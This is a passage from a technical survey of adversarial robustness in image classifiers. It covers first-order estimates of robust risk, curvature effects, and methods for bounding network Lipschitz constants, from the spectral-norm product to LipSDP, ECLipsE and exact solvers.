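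Measured robust accuracy sometimes rises with the radius, which is impossible for true robust accuracy because every shift allowed at a smaller radius is also allowed at a larger one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on networks that read marks on ballots, reports that a VGG-16 network's accuracy was 0 under attack at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255. Keeping the worst shift found for each input at any radius up to the current one removes this kind of error, but the resulting curve is still only a lower bound on robust risk.

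Gradient statistics can give some warning of masking. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) pairs the average gradient norm with measures of how much the gradient's size and direction vary when small random noise is added to the input. Small gradients are more reassuring if their direction stays stable than if it changes after every step. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) instead divides the error of a linear prediction of the loss by the loss, and treats a rise in that ratio after a defence is applied as a sign of masking.

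### The first-order prediction

For very small radii, calculus predicts the slope. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at input x with the label held fixed. The appendix to *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) starts from an exact expression for the change caused by a shift δ,

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇ℓ(x + tδ)·δ dt.

If the gradient barely changes along the way, the right-hand side is close to ∇ℓ(x)·δ. The largest value of that product over all shifts with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is ε·‖∇ℓ(x)‖\*, where the star marks the dual norm. Averaging over the data gives

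R(ε) − R(0) ≈ ε · E‖∇ℓ(x)‖\*.

This is the gradient's ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 shifts and its ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ shifts, as with the linear scorer's weights. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) derives the same expression for a single image, with an error that shrinks like ε².

This average can be far below λ·L, so a curve that is straight at small ε is not evidence for using L as the slope.

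How small ε must be depends on curvature. If the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance, the first-order forecast for one input is off by at most H·ε²/2. With a gradient of length 2 and H = 40, the forecast at ε = 0.01 is 0.02 and the error is at most 0.002. At ε = 0.1 the forecast is 0.2 and the error can be just as large. (ReLU networks have no finite H, strictly speaking, because their gradients jump where a unit switches on or off.)

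For log-loss, the forecast is usually too low at first. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the logits are linear in the input. Log-loss is convex in the logits, so the loss curves upwards within that region. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that upward curvature emerges within a few epochs of training, even in standard ReLU networks.

We can calculate the size of the effect for a two-class example with a margin of 3, where the worst shift lowers the margin by 10 per unit of distance. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), so by the Lipschitz bound, a shift of size ε raises the loss by at most 10·ε.

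| ε | Margin after shift | Actual rise in loss | First-order forecast | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.645 | 0.142 | 3 |
| 0.6 | −3 | 3.00 | 0.285 | 6 |

Although the logits in this example are exactly linear in the input, the loss rises 600-fold as the radius rises 60-fold. As the radius grows, the forecast goes from accurate to ten times too low, and the bound goes from 20 times too high to within a factor of two. Averaging over many inputs reduces the loss curve's upward bend, because some inputs start with small or negative margins, but doesn't remove it.

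This also affects estimates of how far an input is from being misclassified. Finlay and colleagues estimate that distance by dividing the extra loss needed for a mistake by the length of the gradient. In the example, the extra loss is log 2 − 0.049 = 0.645 and the gradient has length 0.474, so the estimate is 1.36, but the true distance is 0.3. Dividing the margin by the rate at which it falls gives the true distance, 3/10, so it is better to linearise the logits than the loss.

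Under an average budget the slope is different, because the adversary can move inputs farther where the loss is steep. For a type-p Wasserstein budget with p above 1 and a smooth loss, Hölder's inequality gives an initial slope of (E‖∇ℓ‖\*^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. If four inputs have gradients of lengths 1, 1, 1 and 5, the slope is 2 under a per-input limit, 2.65 for p = 2, and at least 5 for W1. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai and Jiang, 2023) gives a first-order estimate of accuracy under budgets of this kind and tests it on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models.

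### Tests on trained networks

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test of the first-order prediction. It trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each with six convolutional layers with 64 output channels, followed by a linear layer. The training methods included penalties on the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient, training on one-step attacks, and training on seven-step PGD attacks, each at several strengths, which produced networks with a wide range of gradient norms.

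They then attacked every network with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 levels out of 255, and recorded the share of inputs whose predicted class changed. The results fell close to a single curve when plotted against the average gradient norm, so networks trained in quite different ways were about equally vulnerable if their gradients were equally large. For ten networks trained with the ℓ1 penalty, they repeated the measurement with one-step attacks, iterative attacks and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest shift that changes the prediction. Vulnerability rose almost linearly with the gradient norm for every attack, but the slope varied considerably between attacks.

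A second experiment varied image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had proved that for many standard architectures with random initial weights, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grows with the square root of the number of input values. To check this after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained eight-layer networks with PGD attacks of several strengths. When the PGD training was weak or absent, the average gradient norm on test images grew with the square root of the input size, and vulnerability grew with it. The attacks used to measure vulnerability had a radius of only 0.08% of the pixel range, or 0.2 levels. Vulnerability rose with gradient norm at the same rate for images up to 128 pixels a side, and at a slightly lower rate for images of 256.

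Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. Their plots support the claim that networks with steeper gradients are more vulnerable, but they are weaker evidence that risk is linear in ε, because each plot fixes the radius and varies the network. Risk that grew quadratically in ε could produce the same kind of plot if the networks with steeper gradients also had proportionally more curvature.

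One of their measurements does compare the size of the predicted rise in loss with the size of the measured rise. For the 256-pixel images, they divided the average rise in loss by the attack radius, which gives the average slope between each image and its attacked version. The gradient norms at the clean images were only about half that slope, so even at a radius of 0.2 pixel levels, the first-order prediction accounted for only about half the rise in loss. If the rest were purely quadratic in the radius, doubling the radius would triple the rise. The attack may also have missed the largest possible rise in loss, in which case the prediction falls even further short.

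On the 256-pixel test images, log-loss began to rise after about 40 epochs when PGD training was weak or absent, even though the error rate on clean images kept falling. At any one stage of training, the rise in loss under attack and the drop in accuracy under attack followed a single curve, but that curve moved as training continued. No fixed factor can therefore convert a slope measured for the loss into a slope for the error.

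During training, gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images, so a curve measured on training data would make the same network look much more robust than one measured on held-out data.

For convolutional networks with random weights, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that the network's score can stay nearly linear all the way to the decision boundary. With high probability, the score at an input has absolute value at most a, its gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C. Moving against the gradient over that distance lowers a positive score by at least (2a/C)·(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. Training can change all three quantities, so the theorem doesn't settle how trained networks behave.

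### Curvature and adversarial training

Qin and colleagues measured how far the loss departs from linearity. They define γ(ε, x) as the largest gap, over all shifts δ within ε, between the actual loss and its linear approximation ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x). They prove that the loss can rise by at most the predicted rise plus γ. A shift aligned with the gradient raises the loss by at least the predicted rise minus γ, so the excess robust risk differs from the first-order prediction by at most the average of γ.

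They tracked γ at 8/255 while adversarially training a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. When the training attacks had only one or two steps, γ was around 10. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a log-loss of 2.3, so a linear forecast for such a network would be useless. When the training attacks had four or more steps, γ was around 0.1. That error is small if the attack raises the loss by 1, but large if it raises the loss by 0.1.

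Ordinary and robust networks differ in the same direction on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) drew random pairs of points around each of 10,000 validation images and compared the loss at a weighted average of the two points with the weighted average of their losses. The mean squared gap was about 100 times smaller in two robust models than in an ordinary one. This ratio exaggerates the difference in shape because the gap also shrinks when the loss varies less. If two networks' losses had exactly the same shape but one varied a tenth as much, its squared gap would also be 100 times smaller.

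Random directions are also a poor guide to worst-case risk. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, cited by Qin and colleagues, found the highest curvature along the gradient, the direction an adversary follows first. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) compared random and gradient-based shifts on 512 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, and the linear forecast was much worse for the gradient-based ones. The paper also set some coordinates of each shift to zero, which shortens the shift in ℓ2 but leaves its ℓ∞ size unchanged. The forecast's error depended strongly on the ℓ2 length, in both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so changing all of them by 8/255 moves it by 1.74 in ℓ2. A small ℓ∞ radius can therefore be too large for a linear forecast.

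Lower curvature seems to make networks more robust. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) penalised curvature during training, without using adversarial examples, and the resulting networks were much more robust than ordinary ones. The linear law therefore works best over a wide range for unusual networks, trained in ways that flatten the loss.

### Error at very small radii

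Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) provide the broadest evidence on the shape of the error curve in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*. They measured the drop in accuracy under attack across many networks and fitted power laws A·εᵇ at small radii, where b = 1 means linear growth. For ImageNet networks attacked with FGSM, the exponent was between 0.9 and 1.1 below 0.2 pixel levels. A 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 had an exponent of 0.99 up to one pixel level. On MNIST, networks ranging from linear models to convolutional ones had exponents between 0.9 and 1.2 under FGSM, and PGD gave 1.3 for one fully connected network. An exponent of 1.3 is noticeably nonlinear, because a tenfold increase in radius multiplies the error by about 20.

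The choice of attack can greatly change the exponent. Cubuk and colleagues found an exponent between 1.8 and 2.5 when they used a single step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. That attack is bad at finding the nearest mistake, so its curve is a poor guide to the robust error. The result shows that a weak attack can make a roughly linear relation look quadratic, or a quadratic one look roughly linear.

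Their explanation uses the gap between the two highest logits. If the gap is 2 and a shift closes it at a rate of 10 per unit of distance, the prediction changes at a radius of about 0.2. For MNIST test images, this linear estimate agreed increasingly well with the measured radius as the radius got smaller. If every image's gap closed at the average rate, the error at ε would be approximately the share of images whose gap is below that rate times ε. Cubuk and colleagues found that the density of gaps was roughly constant near zero, the lowest end of the margin distribution in the previous section, so this share is roughly proportional to ε when ε is small. The slope depends on both how many images have very small gaps and how steep the network is.

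The initial slope is also a poor guide to larger radii. At 0.2 pixel levels, the ImageNet networks lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate the loss would reach 100 points between 0.8 and 2 levels, so its growth must slow before then, however strong the attack. NASNet-A, an ordinary network, had a lower excess error at 0.2 levels than two networks trained on one-step attacks, although that training protected them at larger radii.

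For ordinary networks, the fits support linear growth of error up to about 0.2/255 on ImageNet and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues compared defences at radii 20 and 8 times larger, 4/255 and 8/255 respectively. The evidence for linear growth of log-loss covers an even shorter range, given the factor of two that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found at 0.2/255. None of these measurements included upper limits from a verifier.

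The robust error of adversarially trained networks may stay close to linear over a wider range of radii. *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy* (2021) found that the CIFAR-10 accuracy of models based on adversarial training fell approximately linearly with attack radius over the whole plotted range. With the paper's own defence, accuracy fell linearly up to ε = 5 and more slowly after that. The slower decline could mean that the remaining images have large margins, or that the attack failed to find mistakes at larger radii. The attack curve alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

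## Computing the spectral-norm product, and why it overshoots

The network test and the pooled test need a value for L, and for large networks the usual choice is the spectral-norm product. It rests on a simple property of composed functions. If one layer can stretch the distance between two points at most threefold and the next at most fivefold, the pair can stretch it at most fifteenfold. For weight matrices W₁ to W_K and activations with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, such as ReLU, this gives

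L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂,

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm of W. Biases don't appear because they shift both points equally. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, describe this estimate as simple and cheap but typically far too high.

### Dense layers

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a dense layer with weight matrix W. It starts from a random vector v, replaces it with WᵀWv, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Multiplying by WᵀW scales the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v gradually turns toward the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is the length of Wv. For the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and a starting vector with equal components, the estimate is 2.236 before the first round, 2.984 after it and 2.9998 after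 the second.

These values approach 3 from below, because W cannot stretch any unit vector by more than its spectral norm. In a wide layer, convergence can be slow. Suppose a layer has 1,000 singular values, one equal to 3 and the rest equal to 2, and the starting vector has equal components along all of them. The estimate is 2.006 after one round, 2.80 after five and 3.000 after ten. For ten such layers with one round each, the estimated product is about 1,060, while the true product is 59,049.

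*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) therefore favours Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its transpose, then takes the matching root of the result's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). For the same small matrix, it gives successive bounds of 3.162, 3.009 and 3.00006. Rounding errors aside, the bound is still valid if the iteration stops early, though it is looser.

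### Convolutions

A convolution slides a small kernel of weights across an image. It is a linear map, so it can be written as a matrix. With 64 channels in and out on a 32-by-32 grid, a 3-by-3 kernel contains 36,864 weights, but the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries.

A common shortcut reshapes the kernel into a matrix with 64 rows and 576 columns and takes the spectral norm of that. The reshaped matrix describes how the layer computes a single output pixel. It is a piece of the full matrix, so its norm cannot be larger than the layer's. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, prove inequalities that also limit the error in the other direction. For an h-by-w kernel that moves one pixel at a time, they imply

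reshaped norm ≤ true norm ≤ √(h·w) · reshaped norm.

For a 3-by-3 kernel, the true norm can thus be up to three times the reshaped norm. For example, a one-channel kernel that averages nine pixels has nine weights of 1/9, so its reshaped norm is 1/3. It leaves a uniform image unchanged except at the edges, so its true norm is close to 1 (0.994 on a 32-by-32 image with zeros around the border). A kernel with a single weight of 1 at its centre has a norm of 1 by either method. Because the ratio varies between kernels, no fixed correction can repair the shortcut. Over ten layers, the shortcut could make the product too small by a factor of up to 59,049.

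Scaman and Virmaux avoid both the shortcut and the huge matrix. Differentiating ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² for a linear layer f gives WᵀWx, which power iteration needs, and standard software can compute this derivative without writing out W. The calculation includes the layer's actual padding and stride (the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step). The result still approaches the norm from below. To get a guaranteed upper bound, Grishina and colleagues multiply a norm of the four-dimensional kernel by √(h·w). The amount of computation does not depend on the image size, and the bound is at most √(h·w) times the true norm.

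Circular padding, which wraps the image around at its edges, makes the norm of a convolutional layer easier to compute exactly. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) explains that a Fourier transform splits such a layer into one small matrix per frequency, and the layer's norm is the largest of their norms. If the network pads with zeros instead, the norm computed this way can be too low. On a row of three pixels, the kernel (−1, 2, −1) has norm 3 with circular padding and 3.41 with zeros. The gap shrinks for this kernel as the row gets longer, but *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) warns that the circular approximation can be far off for other types of convolution.

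### Activations, normalisation and pooling

ReLU and tanh have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Two smooth alternatives, GELU and Swish, have constants of about 1.13 and 1.1 in the table that Luo and colleagues compiled. Twelve GELU layers therefore multiply the product by about 4.3.

At test time, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation (which includes a small constant to prevent division by zero) and multiplies by a learned gain. Its factor in the product is the largest absolute ratio of gain to standard deviation across channels. A channel with a gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a factor of 10. This rule does not apply during training, because the mean and standard deviation then depend on the other images in the batch.

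It is better to fold this scaling into the preceding layer's weights before taking the norm. Suppose a layer multiplies two channels by 1 and 10, and batch normalisation then divides them by 1 and 10. The separate norms are 10 and 1, so their product is 10, but the combined operation leaves every input unchanged, so its norm is 1.

For pooling, the factor depends on the operation. Averaging a channel over an 8-by-8 grid has a factor of 1/√64 = 1/8, and summing it has a factor of √64 = 8. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) derives the rule for both from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Max-pooling has an ℓ2 factor of 1, the value Scaman and Virmaux list, only if the windows don't overlap. With 3-by-3 windows placed every two pixels, one bright pixel can be the maximum of four windows. Raising that pixel by 1 then raises four outputs by 1 each, which moves the output by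 √4 = 2 in ℓ2.

### Skip connections and the loss

A residual block computes x + φ(x), where φ is the branch, and its factor in the product is 1 plus the branch's Lipschitz constant. If every branch has a constant of 0.5, twenty blocks contribute 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. This factor is calculated as if the branch's output always changed in the same direction as the input. If φ(x) = −0.5·x, the block halves every distance, but its factor is still 1.5.

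For networks with more complicated skip connections, Luo and colleagues multiply the constants along each path from input to output and add the products. Two residual blocks with branch constant c have four paths, so the sum is 1 + c + c + c² = (1 + c)².

To bound the risk, we must also multiply the product by the loss's factor λ, which is at most √2 for log-loss in ℓ2. With two classes, log-loss depends only on the difference between the logits and never changes by more than that difference does, so bounding the difference directly can give a much tighter result. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does this by replacing the last layer's spectral norm with the length of the difference between two rows of its weight matrix. If the rows are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the spectral norm is 4.24, and multiplying by √2 gives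 6. The difference between the rows is (0, 2), which has length 2, so the resulting bound on the risk is a third as large.

### Why attention has no global constant

Dot-product self-attention, the transformer layer that lets each token use information from the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. For each token, the layer scores every token in the sequence, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns a weighted average of the tokens' values. The weights and the values both depend on the input, and the layer multiplies them together.

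Suppose each token is a single number, and the score of one token against another is their product. The sequence is 0, t, −t. The first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the plain average of the three tokens, which is 0. If the first token increases slightly to a, its scores against the other two become a·t and −a·t. Weight moves from −t to t in proportion to a·t, and each unit of weight moved changes the average by 2t. Including the first token's own contribution, its output changes at a rate of (1 + 2t²)/3. This rate is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no single constant can bound it for all inputs.

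Attention has a finite local Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a bounded region. Luo and colleagues collect several upper bounds on this constant, which grow with the length of the sequence and roughly with the square of the inputs' size. Many transformers keep the inputs to attention bounded by normalising each token first, but normalisation divides by a standard deviation that can be almost zero. With a typical stabilising constant of 10⁻⁵ added to the variance, the normalisation step has a Lipschitz constant of about 316 before any learned gain. The product for the whole network is then finite but extremely large.

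### Where the extra size comes from

Scaman and Virmaux note that the product equals L only if the direction in which each layer's output is longest becomes, after the activation, the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 1, and the next multiplies them by 1 and 10, both layers have norm 10 and the product of the norms is 100. But together the layers multiply each coordinate by 10, so L is only 10.

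ReLUs can also prevent the layers from all stretching an input by their full norms at once. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so L = 1. Each of its two weight matrices has norm √2, so the product is 2. The product is too high because the two units are never on together. Without the ReLUs, the same weights would compute 2x and the product would be exact. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the product is a valid bound for any 1-Lipschitz activation. It therefore does not use the fact that ReLU slopes lie between 0 and 1, as tighter estimators do.

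Multiplying the weight matrices together before taking the norm can also overshoot the true constant. For the function above, the norm of the combined matrix is 2, which is higher than the true constant. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Zhou and Schoellig, 2019) uses this norm as a lower bound on L. That bound holds for tanh networks without biases, because near zero they behave like the same network without activations, but it can fail for ReLU networks.

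Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much misalignment inflates the product in an idealised case where one singular value dominates each layer and the dominant directions are random. In a wide layer, two random directions are almost perpendicular. The pattern of ReLU gates that maximises their overlap keeps only the coordinates on which they have the same sign, and the overlap then tends to 1/π. The product therefore exceeds L by a factor of at least about π for each activation layer. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so the factor is at least about π⁴, or 97. This figure is only a guide, because trained layers need not have random directions or a single dominant singular value.

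These factors compound with depth. Zhou and Schoellig studied networks with random Gaussian weights and showed that the bound on the expected product grows exponentially with the number of layers. If the weights of an n-by-n layer have standard deviation √(2/n), a common starting point for ReLU networks, the layer's spectral norm is about 2.83. But the layer stretches a typical vector by only about 1.41, and the ReLU gates then remove about half of the squared length. A typical small shift is therefore about as long after ten layers as it was at the start, while the product of the spectral norms is about 33,000. The looseness ratio is smaller than 33,000 because L is a maximum over all inputs and directions, and so is larger than this typical stretch. These figures also describe the network before training, which changes the weights.

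### The same function written with different weights

A two-unit network shows that the product depends on more than the function. Let

f(x) = 0.1·ReLU(3x₁) + 1·ReLU(x₂).

The first layer multiplies the coordinates by 3 and 1, so its norm is 3. The second layer has weights (0.1, 1), so its norm is √1.01 ≈ 1.005. The product of the two norms is about 3.015. The gradient is largest when both units are on, where it equals (0.3, 1), so L = √1.09 ≈ 1.044.

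The first layer stretches x₁ most, but the second layer gives that coordinate little weight. Since ReLU(a·x) = a·ReLU(x) for any positive a, we can move part of the factor 3 into the second layer without changing f. The table compares four ways to write the first term, with the second term fixed.

| First term | First layer's norm | Second layer's norm | Product | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
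| 0.001·ReLU(300x₁) | 300 | 1.000 | 300 | 287 |
| 0.1·ReLU(3x₁) | 3 | 1.005 | 3.015 | 2.89 |
| 0.5·ReLU(0.6x₁) | 1 | 1.118 | 1.118 | 1.07 |
| 0.3·ReLU(x₁) | 1 | 1.044 | 1.044 | 1.00 |

All four networks have the same predictions and the same robust risk at every radius, so in the network test the differences between their spectral-norm products would be entirely error. If ten blocks each had a looseness ratio of 2.89 and their true constants multiplied exactly, the ratio for the whole network would be 2.89¹⁰, or about 40,000. This figure illustrates compounding and is not an estimate for any real network. Better-balanced weights would lower it, and blocks whose steepest directions did not line up would raise it.

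Scaling a whole layer up and the next one down by the same factor leaves the product unchanged, so the product changes only when different units get different factors. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses the same symmetry in a related problem, bounding how much the output changes when the weights change. It shows that bounds based on ordinary norms of the weights can be arbitrarily pessimistic.

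Training choices can therefore change the product without affecting robustness. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours splitting the first term's factor of 0.3 equally between the layers. That would lower the product from 3.015 to 1.14 without changing the function. If a network trained with weight decay has a smaller product than one trained without it, part of the difference may come from this rebalancing.

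In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Wang and Manchester (2023) use this freedom by training networks with adjustable scalings on either side of each activation. Their method guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 even when the product of the layers' spectral norms exceeds 1.

### Errors that make the bound invalid

Misalignment, gating and poor scaling make the product too large, but it is still an upper bound on L. Programming errors can make the computed product smaller than L, in which case it is no longer an upper bound.

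Tobler and colleagues found such an error in Leino and colleagues' program for certifying predictions. They trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This should not meaningfully change the Lipschitz constants, but the program returned very small ones. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust to ℓ2 shifts of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

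That failure came from a bug, but rounding could also make the same program compute a constant of zero for very small weights. The program also used power iteration, which can give too low an estimate if it has not converged. Tobler and colleagues' own certifier uses exact fractions, and they formally verified its code.

Leaving out part of the network can make the product just as inaccurate. If the network divides pixel values by 0.25 before the first layer and the radius is measured in the original pixel values, the product needs an extra factor of 4. For the twenty residual blocks with branch constants of 0.5, ignoring the skip connections gives 0.5²⁰, or about one millionth, instead of 3,325.

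Mixing norms causes a similar error. Spectral norms measure stretching in ℓ2, but many experiments limit shifts in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ shift of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Multiplying the spectral-norm product by 8/255 (about 0.031) instead of 1.74 makes the predicted change 55 times too small.

A Jacobian lower bound can expose some of these mistakes. If the Jacobian at any sampled input has a spectral norm larger than the product, the product is wrong. A wrong product can still pass this check, because the correct product is often so loose that a value 55 times smaller would still exceed the spectral norm of every sampled Jacobian.

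## How far the product exceeds the true constant in trained networks

Nobody can compute L for a large network, so the looseness ratio has to come from a bracket. Write P for the spectral-norm product, U for a tighter upper bound and J for a Jacobian lower bound. Since J ≤ L ≤ U ≤ P,

P/U ≤ P/L ≤ P/J.

If P = 1,000, U = 400 and J = 20, the product P is certainly at least 2.5 times too large and could be up to 50 times too large. The gap between those factors could come from U being too high, or from J being too low because its sample missed steep places.

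### Lower bounds from sampled inputs

J is the largest spectral norm of the network's Jacobian over a sample of inputs, and L cannot be smaller than J. Computing J takes one backward pass through the network per class for every image. For an ImageNet classifier, each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimate that covering all 1.2 million training images would take almost as much computation as training the network. They used 200,000 images for ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, and 50,000 for a vision transformer, an attention-based classifier that has no finite product.

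Another lower bound is the steepest slope between any two inputs in the sample, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖. It is usually weaker, because the slope between two distant points averages the local slopes between them. In one small network, Khromov and Singh got a lower bound of 19.4 from Jacobians and 8.8 from pairs of training inputs.

In rare cases, software can return a J that is too high. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has L = 1. PyTorch, a standard software library, sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a derivative of 2 at x = 0. They also prove that almost every choice of weights avoids this problem.

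### Upper bounds below the product

Several methods try to give a tighter bound than the product when layers stretch different directions. A useful test case is the earlier pair of layers that each stretch a different coordinate tenfold, with ReLUs added between them. The true constant is still 10, and the product is still 100.

SeqLip, a method from Scaman and Virmaux, splits each weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. If the matrix has activation layers on both sides, the square root of the stretch is assigned to each side. For each activation layer, SeqLip then finds the largest norm that the pieces on either side can have together under any on/off setting of the ReLUs between them, and it multiplies these norms across layers. A layer with n units has 2ⁿ settings, so for wide layers Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search. This search may miss the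 setting with the largest norm, so its result is a heuristic estimate, not a guaranteed upper bound. They ran the greedy version on AlexNet, an image classifier with eight weight layers.

LipLT, which Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the identity ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The first half is linear, so the matrices on either side of it can be multiplied before taking the norm. For two layers this gives

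L ≤ ½·‖W₂W₁‖₂ + ½·‖W₂‖₂·‖W₁‖₂,

which never exceeds the product. Deeper networks need the same step at every layer, and the number of norms to compute grows with the square of the depth. Fazlyab and colleagues used the bound while training convolutional classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs.

LipSDP (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that a ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. Take two inputs to the network, and for one hidden unit let a be the difference between the two numbers entering it and b the difference between the two numbers leaving it. Then b·(a − b) is never negative. LipSDP gives each unit a non-negative weight and searches for the smallest γ such that

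γ·‖change in input‖² − ‖change in output‖² ≥ weighted sum of all the b·(a − b)

for every set of differences, including ones the network cannot produce. The right-hand side is never negative for the real network, so L ≤ √γ.

This search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation. Syed and Hu describe LipSDP as the least conservative bound with a polynomial-time guarantee for such activations. But it uses one large matrix with rows for the units of every layer, which makes it hard to use on large networks. In *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (Bose, 2022), LipSDP produced bounds for fully connected MNIST networks but needed too much computing power for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

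The most accurate version of LipSDP, LipSDP-Network, does not give a valid upper bound. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani) cites a published counterexample. The valid versions are LipSDP-Neuron, which uses a separate weight for each unit, and LipSDP-Layer, which uses one weight per layer.

ECLipsE splits the large matrix condition exactly into a chain of smaller ones, each the size of a single layer. It chooses the weights one layer at a time, based only on the next layer. The bound is still valid but can be higher than LipSDP's, because a choice that suits the next layer may not suit later ones. ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small optimisation with a formula that gives all units in a layer the same weight. Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times over earlier methods.

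In 2025, Syed and Hu showed that the ECLipsE-Fast formula belongs to a larger family. One alternative multiplies the ECLipsE-Fast weight by a constant c between 0 and 2. Another, ECLipsE-GC, gives each unit its own weight, computed from the sum of a matrix row, which avoids computing a spectral norm at each layer. On three-layer MNIST networks with 100 to 400 units per layer, the best of the new bounds was 3 to 8% below ECLipsE-Fast. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, it was 9% lower. The largest network they tried had 100 layers of 160 units. The best bound and value of c varied between networks, so they suggest computing all the bounds and keeping the lowest. They did not report the product or a lower bound on the true constant for these networks, so their results can't be used to estimate how far the product exceeds the true constant.

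All these upper bounds can overestimate L because they let each ReLU take any slope between 0 and 1 independently of the others. For example, stacking ten copies of the earlier function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) gives a network with ten hidden layers that still computes f(x) = x, so L = 1. The first and last weight matrices have norm √2 and the nine in between have norm 2, so the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If both units in each pair could be on at once, the network would multiply its input by 1,024, so any bound that allows this must be at least 1,024.

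| Estimate | Opposed stretches (L = 10) | Ten-layer identity (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm product | 100 | 1,024 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 70.9 | 1,024 |
| LipLT | 55 | 1,024 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 50.5 | 1,024 |
| ECLipsE-GC (c = 1) | 10 | 1,024 |
| ECLipsE | 10 | 1,024 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 10 | 1,024 |
| SeqLip with a full search | 10 | 1,024 |
| Jacobian at a positive input | 10 | 1 |

The Jacobian is exact in both cases, but it can fall far below the true constant for other functions. For example, a loss with slope 100 between 0.5 and 0.501 and slope 0.1 elsewhere has L = 100. A sample of 1,000 uniform inputs misses the steep interval 37% of the time, and J is then 0.1.

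### Exact constants and local bounds

LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's exact solver, keeps track of which units can be on together. It gives each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1, uses linear inequalities to tie that variable to the sign of the unit's input, and maximises the size of the gradient over a bounded region. If the solver stops early, its current upper bound is still valid. Their main comparison used the ℓ∞ norm and networks with 60 or 70 hidden units, and each run took about a minute on average.

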